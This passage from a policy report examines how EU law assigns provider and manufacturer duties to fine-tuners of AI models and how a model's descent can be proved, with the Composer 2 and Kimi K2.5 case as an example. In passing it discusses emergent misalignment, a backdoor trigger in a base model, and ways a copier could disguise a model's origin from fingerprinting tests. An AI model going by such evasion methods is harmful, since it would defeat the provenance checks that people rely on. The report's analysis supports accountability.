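In the last row, the modifier spent three times as much compute as the original developer. This is reportedly close to the case of Composer 2, which the next section covers. The modifier's compute is nine times the threshold, so it would clearly count as a provider. It spent three quarters of the total compute, but that does not mean it contributed three quarters of the model's abilities, since compute does not measure that either.

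The result also depends on which compute is counted. For models without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. For models with systemic risk, compute used to generate private training data counts too, even if the developer discards the data. Compute used to train a stronger model to learn from does not count in either case, so copying abilities from one can change a model considerably while adding very little to the counted compute.

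A relative threshold lets modifiers of the largest models use an oddly large amount of compute without becoming providers. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a modifier can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a new model from scratch with that much compute would take it to more than three times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, and chose it because developers can estimate it easily. The guidelines describe the one-third criterion as indicative and call for case-by-case assessment, so a small but dangerous fine-tune could still be treated as significant. But in a Q&A, the Commission presents the threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider and assures developers that most fine-tuning falls below it. A company with a small fine-tune could reasonably conclude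 that it has no provider duties.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

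The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product, and its recitals specify that providers of AI systems are manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can claim for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. This would cover injury from the dangerous dose but not discrimination alone, so other laws would have to deal with a fine-tuned model's racial bias.

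Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. If product safety law has a threshold for what is substantial, that threshold applies. Otherwise the modification has to meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
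- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Neither condition mentions compute, and the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act expressly do not apply to liability law. A fine-tune on 6,000 examples that misaligned a model would clearly increase the risk. But if the original maker's risk assessment had foreseen this kind of change, the fine-tune might not meet the first condition, and so might not count as a substantial modification. A fine-tuner can usually expect to count as a manufacturer anyway, because the term also covers anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name.

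It may be harder to decide whether the fine-tuning took place outside the original maker's control. The maker keeps control of a product if it authorises or consents to a modification, or can still supply updates. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers seems to keep control. If a company publishes weights under a licence that permits modification, one could argue either way. The licence looks like an authorisation, but according to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of other components merely by making it technically possible. No court has ruled on this yet.

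Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds a commercial product on such a model can be liable for defects in the model, while the model's maker is not. Base models released before the new Directive applies remain under the old rules, but Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification can bring an older product under the new Directive. A company that fine-tunes a 2025 model in 2027 should therefore expect the new Directive to apply to its version.

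### Which part did the fine-tune affect?

One defence in the Directive depends on whether a fine-tune can be separated from its base model. Whoever modifies a product is not liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This is easy to apply to a car, because replacing the brakes does not affect the airbags.

A neural network has no such obvious parts. Even with a LoRA adapter, a fine-tuner could not rely on the frozen base weights alone, because the adapter changes their inputs. It would be more sensible to treat a behaviour as the part and test whether the base model already had it. If a backdoor in the base model gives the same harmful answer to the same trigger before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuner has a good case. If the harm appears only after fine-tuning, the defence will probably fail, even if most of what produced the harmful answer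 came from pre-training.

The maker of the base model has a defence if it can show that the defect probably did not exist when it put the model on the market. If the harm needed both the base model and the fine-tune, the maker can point out that the base model answered the question safely. The fine-tuner would then be liable for the entire harm. This would attribute the whole interaction between the two stages to the later one, as Zheng and colleagues' rule for dividing credit does.

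The injured person could reply that the base model was defective from the start because fine-tuning made it dangerous too easily. Courts have to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and companies often release base models for others to fine-tune. The best evidence would come from repeating the fine-tune on comparable base models. If most remained safe, this model's susceptibility would look like a defect. If they all became misaligned, it would be hard to argue that people were entitled to expect better, at least until somebody finds a base model that stays safe after the same fine-tune.

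Under the rules on evidence, the customer is unlikely to need to do any of this research. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the defendant proves otherwise. The methods in this report would therefore be most useful to the companies, to rebut a presumption or to recover money from each other.

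These rules don't cover every kind of harm, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes one part of that debate, the difficulty of assigning responsibility among companies that contribute to the same AI product.

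### Proposals for downstream developers

Because compute is a weak proxy, Hacker and Holweg (2025) propose in *The regulation of fine-tuning* to combine a compute threshold with consequence scanning, which looks for risks that a modification introduces or increases. A small fine-tune that misaligned a model could then count as a substantial modification. They would also use the same test under the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, so that every new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer under the Directive.

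A single test would be simpler for companies, but the two laws have different purposes. The developer of a tiny fine-tune that endangers patients should be liable, but it is less obvious that they should also have to write a copyright policy.

Hacker and Holweg recommend testing the base and modified models together, and their proposal depends most on the technical evidence from these tests. The tests would have to include questions far from the subject of the fine-tune, and a control model fine-tuned on harmless data. Model diffing could help identify what else to test, unless the developer has hidden the fine-tune's traces.

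In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare regulating downstream developers directly, requiring upstream developers to reduce the risks of later modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Downstream developers are numerous and often know little about the base model, while upstream developers cannot predict every modification. Williams and colleagues expect some upstream regulation to be necessary. They also recommend voluntary guidance, and would reserve direct regulation for downstream developers who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

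To justify placing duties on base-model developers, regulators would need evidence that these developers can reduce the harm from fine-tuning. There is little such evidence for emergent misalignment, since changing the pre-training data did not reliably help. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could screen its customers' data, but would probably miss cases like the false-fact data. Base-model developers could still test how well their safeguards survive a range of typical fine-tunes and publish the results, which would help downstream developers choose a base model.

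In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (2026), Leyi Zhang criticises the law for treating fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it capability reconfiguration, because it changes a model's behaviour, risks and suitable uses. Zhang would base liability on control over capabilities, with a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, separate liability for the data, and an objective standard for which new capabilities a developer should have foreseen. Fine-tuners would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

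This account has the advantage of applying whether a fine-tune creates an ability or only elicits one. If a base model gives dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts and a fine-tuned version gives them every time, the fine-tune has changed the risk either way. Basing liability on control is harder, because a fine-tuner controls the new data but not the features of the base model that determine how far that data's effects spread, and often can't see the pre-training data that produced those features. Experiments with several fine-tunes and base models would help show which effects a competent developer could have predicted.

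The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers existing law and only unintentional harms. It concludes that English law can already resolve most disputes over AI liability. This may well be right, because courts can reach a decision without working out how much of the harm came from the base model and how much from fine-tuning. In a negligence claim, the most useful evidence would be what the developers knew at the time and what careful training would have changed. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones, has been public knowledge since 2025, so a company that fine-tunes a model today would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such effects.

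Nearly all of these tests require the exact base model, the fine-tuning data and the training settings. A company that deletes them may be unable to prove its defence, and an outside investigator without access to them can do little more than prompt the finished model. Zhang's proposed duty to keep records would be useful under any of the other approaches and would cost much less than trying to reconstruct a training run after an accident.

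## Who owns a fine-tuned model, and can its descent be proved?

A company that wants to enforce a licence on its base model first has to show that the weights of someone else's model came from it. This question of descent, or provenance, has a yes-or-no answer, unlike the question of how much the base contributed. A copy with a single changed weight and a model that another company has trained for a further year both descend from the base. The base accounts for practically everything the copy can do, but possibly for much less of what the other company's model can do. Proof of descent therefore doesn't show how much of a product's value came from the base.

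### Comparing weights and activations

With both sets of weights, descent is usually easy to establish. Fine-tuning seldom moves weights far, whereas separately trained models look unrelated when compared position by position. Somebody who wants to hide a model's descent can reorder its hidden units, which changes none of its outputs but ruins this comparison. Better tests use quantities that survive such disguises. In attention, for example, two matrices W_Q and W_K matter mainly through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

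(W_QM)(M⁻¹W_Kᵀ) = W_QW_Kᵀ,

so a disguise that rewrites both matrices in this way leaves the product unchanged.

Other tests compare activations. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, subtract a model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, and average the resulting directions over the middle layers. They compute the cosine similarity between the directions of two models. Quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits, scored 0.97 to 0.99 against their base models. LoRA fine-tunes scored 0.80 to 0.96, other fine-tunes 0.68 to 0.93 and merges 0.67 to 0.79, while independently trained models scored close to zero. The method identified the correct family out of six for all 76 derived models. It worked least well on pruned models, which have had many of their weights deleted. A pruned Llama model scored only about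 0.3 against its relatives.

The cosine depends on the order of the numbers in the residual stream. Someone who copied a model could bring the score close to zero by reordering those numbers consistently throughout the model, which wouldn't change its answers. The method is therefore more reliable for catching companies that modify a model for ordinary reasons than those that want to hide its origin.

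### Shared mistakes

Most commercial models run on their makers' servers, so outsiders see only the text they produce. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, describe a test for this situation. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out who copied from whom by looking at inherited variants. Right answers are poor evidence of descent because all good models give them, so Stemma looks for distinctive wrong ones:

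1. Give the base model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, rotating the order of the options so that each answer appears once in every position.
2. Keep the questions on which it chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the rotations and an unrelated model mostly does not.
3. Select the 40 on which the base model most clearly prefers its wrong answer, with a penalty if the unrelated model shares it.
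4. Put these to the suspect model in all four rotations and count how many of the 160 answers match.

In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as the pre-trained model on 39 of 40 selected questions. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10, the number expected from guessing.

The full test covered 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related ones, compared with at most 19.4% for four earlier methods. Part of that lead arose because many suspects received their questions in a chat format and the pre-trained base models did not. When every model received plain text, the best earlier method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. Stemma also performed well when the suspects ran with different system prompts, retrieved documents or sampling settings.

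A 1% error rate is still high for a search through many models. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 models, of which 10 descend from a particular base. It would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about ten, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a score as the only basis for enforcement.

The error rates combine all the related pairs, which included fine-tunes, adapters, merges, quantised models and distilled models, so they don't show which modification hides descent best. A match also doesn't show which model came first, since the test counts a pre-trained model as related to its own instruction-tuned descendant. That takes other evidence, such as release dates or training records. Because the questions come from a public set, a company that knew about the test could train its model to answer them differently.

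### Shared data can look like shared descent

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) reported a result that casts doubt on any test based on outputs. They gave 32 models 250 unfinished sentences and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens for each, read from a layer near the end of the model. To measure how similar two models are, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, then averaged over the sentences. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. A corrected score subtracts the overlap between lists for different sentences, which reflects shared vocabulary and common words.

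| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separately trained | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of one model family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Pairs of models that shared data but no weights scored higher than pairs made up of a fine-tune and its base. There were only three pairs of each kind, and the corrected difference was small. But the effect of shared data also appeared in models from other organisations, including one with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and one that is not a transformer.

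The three fine-tuned models had also been trained unusually heavily, on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. The similarity between the pre-trained Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version was 0.81, which would be hard to explain by shared data alone. Scores around 0.3 to 0.5 are ambiguous, because in that range extensive fine-tuning of someone else's model looks much like training a new model independently on the same public text.

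Wu and colleagues also asked which of 33 candidates was closest to each of five R1 fine-tunes. The true base came first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the instruction-tuned version of the same base came first. When they removed the true base from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first all five times. The method always ranks some candidate first, so a first-place result doesn't show that the true base was on the list.

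Quantisation had little effect on the similarity score. Models stored at 8 bits per weight scored 0.92 against the original, and those stored at 4 bits scored 0.82 to 0.85. The lowest score is barely above the 0.81 between the two Qwen versions, so the measure may not distinguish a compressed copy from a light fine-tune.

### Searching for several ancestors

A model may have more than one ancestor, for example when somebody fine-tunes a fine-tune. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore return a set of likely ancestors instead of a single winner:

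1. Measure how much the suspect's outputs differ from each candidate's on up to 100,000 prompts.
2. Find the closest candidate and calculate how far it stands out from the average.
3. Shuffle the differences among the candidates 1,000 times, and count how often the closest one stands out at least as much by chance.
4. If that happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, move the candidate into the set and repeat with the others. Otherwise stop.

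They prove that, given enough prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with at least 95% probability. They tested this on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

The guarantee protects against missing an ancestor but not against naming an unrelated model, so a method that named all 50 candidates would also satisfy it. Their proof that the set contains only true ancestors assumes that every ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model is, and TokenPrint's results suggest that shared training data could break this assumption. Qiu and colleagues also propose using the probability from step 3 as evidence that a model is not a copy. It averaged above 0.85 when no ancestor was on the list and was near zero when one was. But the probability would also be high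 for a model copied from a base that was not on the list.

### The Composer 2 case

A model's internal name was the decisive evidence in the best-known dispute of 2026. On 19 March, Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post did not name a base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a debugging server within hours of the launch and found that requests went to a model called "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

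Kimi K2.5 is an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. It had already been post-trained and could work as an agent. According to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's head of pre-training wrote that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's and asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence, but later deleted the post. The tokenizer was weaker evidence than the name, because anyone can reuse a published tokenizer with newly trained weights.

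Cursor soon confirmed the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In its official statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was proud that K2.5 had provided the foundation, and explained that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

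Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. VentureBeat and eWeek both report the figure as a share of total compute, though The Decoder reports it as a share of pre-training. If it is a share of the total, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, far above the AI Act's one-third threshold.

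Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 as the base and allows a better comparison. Cursor continued pre-training on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of its own product. The table gives scores in per cent, with Moonshot's own results for K2.5 in the middle column.

| Test | K2.5, tested by Cursor | K2.5, tested by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
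|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Cursor's training added 25.3 points on CursorBench, but only 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, or 0.7 using Moonshot's figure. CursorBench is drawn from the work of Cursor's engineers, so it favours a model trained in Cursor's software, though it may also be closer to what customers pay for. Cursor also reports that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the best score across several attempts, which suggests that it did more than increase the frequency of solutions the model could already produce.

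The successor, Composer 2.5, shows that a share of compute is a poor measure of what the base model contributed. It started from the same K2.5 weights, but handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%. The base's share therefore fell from 25% to 15% because Cursor trained for longer, although Moonshot's contribution had not changed.

It is unclear whether an output test would have identified K2.5 without the internal name. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, while Stemma's benchmark had no model above 14 billion and TokenPrint's main pool had none above 32 billion. Neither paper tested a fine-tune known to have used several times as much compute as its base model.

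A model's descent can matter to others even when the owner of the base model is satisfied. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor, by then part of SpaceX, told two US House committees in November 2026 that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

### Copyright, contracts and trade secrets

Proving descent only helps the maker of a base model if it has a right over what others do with the weights. Whether copyright gives it that right is uncertain, and courts do not seem to have ruled on it. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and an algorithm sets the weights. A developer could argue that people chose the architecture, the data and the training goals. It could also point out that the law protects compiled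 software, although a machine produces the final code. But compiled software carries over what a programmer wrote, while weights mostly reflect patterns in text by other people. For pre-trained weights, the argument against copyright seems somewhat stronger than the argument for it. The same seems to hold for fine-tuned weights, since the same kind of algorithm sets them.

Whether the weights contain copies of other people's works is a separate question. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. If the Munich view prevails, a company that distributes a fine-tune could be liable for texts that the base model had memorised before the company received it.

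If copyright does protect weights, a fine-tuned model is probably a derivative work, and its maker needs permission from the owner of the base model. Under US law, the copyright in a derivative work covers only the material its author added. For a fine-tuned model, that material would most obviously be the difference between its weights and those of the base. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 3.00 to 3.02, the fine-tuner could claim the 0.02 but not the 3.00. Subtraction can therefore divide the weights between the two owners, even when nobody can determine how much each contributed to the model's behaviour.

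How much the base and the fine-tuning each contributed would matter again if the base's owner won its case. To claim the infringer's profits, a US copyright owner only has to prove the infringer's revenue. The infringer then has to show which part of the profit came from something other than the copied work. Without the commercial agreement, in a case like this over Composer 2, Cursor would have had to argue about the figures in the table above even after a finding of descent.

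If weights have no copyright, a public licence can still work as a contract, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If one company accepts the licence and then breaks it by posting the weights elsewhere, a second company that downloads them there may not have agreed to any terms. The base model's maker might then be able to sue only the first company. Companies can also sign a separate contract that replaces the public licence. The agreement that covered Cursor's use of K2.5 may have had its own terms on attribution, but the companies have not published it.

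Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can protect an unpublished fine-tune, including the weight difference, the training data and the recipe, even when it cannot protect the base model because anyone may download the weights. Trade secret law may be the firmest basis for Cursor's rights in Composer 2, since customers can use the model but cannot obtain its weights. It does not stop a competitor from developing the same abilities independently.

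### The Kimi and Llama licences

Because the law is uncertain, licence terms matter a lot. Kimi K2.5 comes with the MIT licence, which is short and permissive, plus one condition for large commercial users. Tepix quoted that condition on Hacker News when the model appeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, from 2024, is longer and has more detailed rules for fine-tunes.

| Issue | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
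|---|---|---|
| Who must display the base's name | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Anyone who makes the model, or a product containing it, available |
| Where | Prominently on the user interface | On a website, interface, blog post, "about" page or in documentation |
| Name of a new model | No rule | Must begin with "Llama" |
| Separate permission | Not required | Required for companies with over 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out |
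| Models trained on its outputs | No rule | Same naming rule |
| Ownership of modifications | Not mentioned | Belongs to the modifier, subject to Meta's rights in the original |

Both licences apply their display duties to derivative works, however little of the work comes from the base. A company that fine-tunes with three times the base model's training compute has the same duty as one that trains a small adapter. In late 2025 Cursor had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or over $80 million a month, well above the threshold in Kimi's licence. VentureBeat suggests Cursor may not have met the attribution duty at launch. Moonshot's later statement makes a breach less likely but doesn't mention attribution.

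Llama's naming rule also covers models that don't inherit Llama's weights. A model trained from random weights on text generated by Llama would have to carry the name, even though comparing their weights would show no relationship. The rule also seems hard to enforce. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models in TokenPrint's tests, is a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 but has "Llama" in the middle of its name instead of at the start.

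Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the licence of K3, released in July 2026. It requires companies that offer models as a service to get a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in twelve months. The K2.5 threshold was $20 million in a single month, and companies that exceeded it only had to display the name.

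### Adapters and merged models

A LoRA adapter distributed without its base contains none of the base's weights, so its trainer has a good claim to own the file, as far as anyone can own weights. Whether the adapter is also a derivative work of the base is less clear. Two American cases about video games support different answers. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), an appeals court allowed a device that altered games while they ran, partly because it produced no lasting new version. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the same court ruled against a company that sold new levels for a game, although the files contained none of the game's artwork and only specified which of its pictures to display. An adapter resembles those level files because it is also permanent and useless without the original. However, the court relied on the levels continuing the game's story, and an adapter doesn't continue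 a story.

A contract could avoid this difficulty. Someone who accepted Llama's licence to train an adapter has used Llama to create a model, so they probably have to follow the naming rule whatever copyright law says. Anyone who runs the adapter also needs the right to use the base. The chatbot Vicuna's developers relied on this in 2023. Meta's licence did not let them distribute the original LLaMA weights, so they published only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and users had to get the base from Meta and add the difference to it.

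Testing an adapter's descent also works differently. One could attach the adapter to every base with matrices of the right size and see where it works best, since adapters generally lose much of their effect on unrelated models. Running the adapter on a single base and applying Stemma would be less informative, because it would only detect that base, which is present in full.

For a merged model, a test usually has to distinguish between parents that share a base. The output tests above are not designed for this. Stemma treats every model in a family as related, and the several ancestors in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark are successive generations, not the parents of a merge. With access to the weights, there is a more direct method. Suppose the merged model is θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + … + cₙτₙ, where each τ is one parent's weight difference. If these differences are nearly perpendicular, an investigator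 can subtract θ₀ to get the merged difference τ and calculate

cᵢ ≈ (τ · τᵢ) / ‖τᵢ‖².

A coefficient clearly above zero is good evidence that the parent was used in the merge. Merging methods such as TIES, which discard many changes, would make the estimate less accurate.

Merging models does not make the owners of the parent models joint owners of the result. In US law, joint authorship requires that the authors intended to combine their work, and the makers of public fine-tunes have often never heard of each other. Each maker may have separate rights over the part it supplied, and so may the base model's maker. Whoever merges the models has to comply with all the licences, which may be impossible. If one parent's licence forbids commercial use and another's requires that every derivative allow it, nobody can distribute the merged model without breaking one of them, unless an owner agrees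 to an exception.
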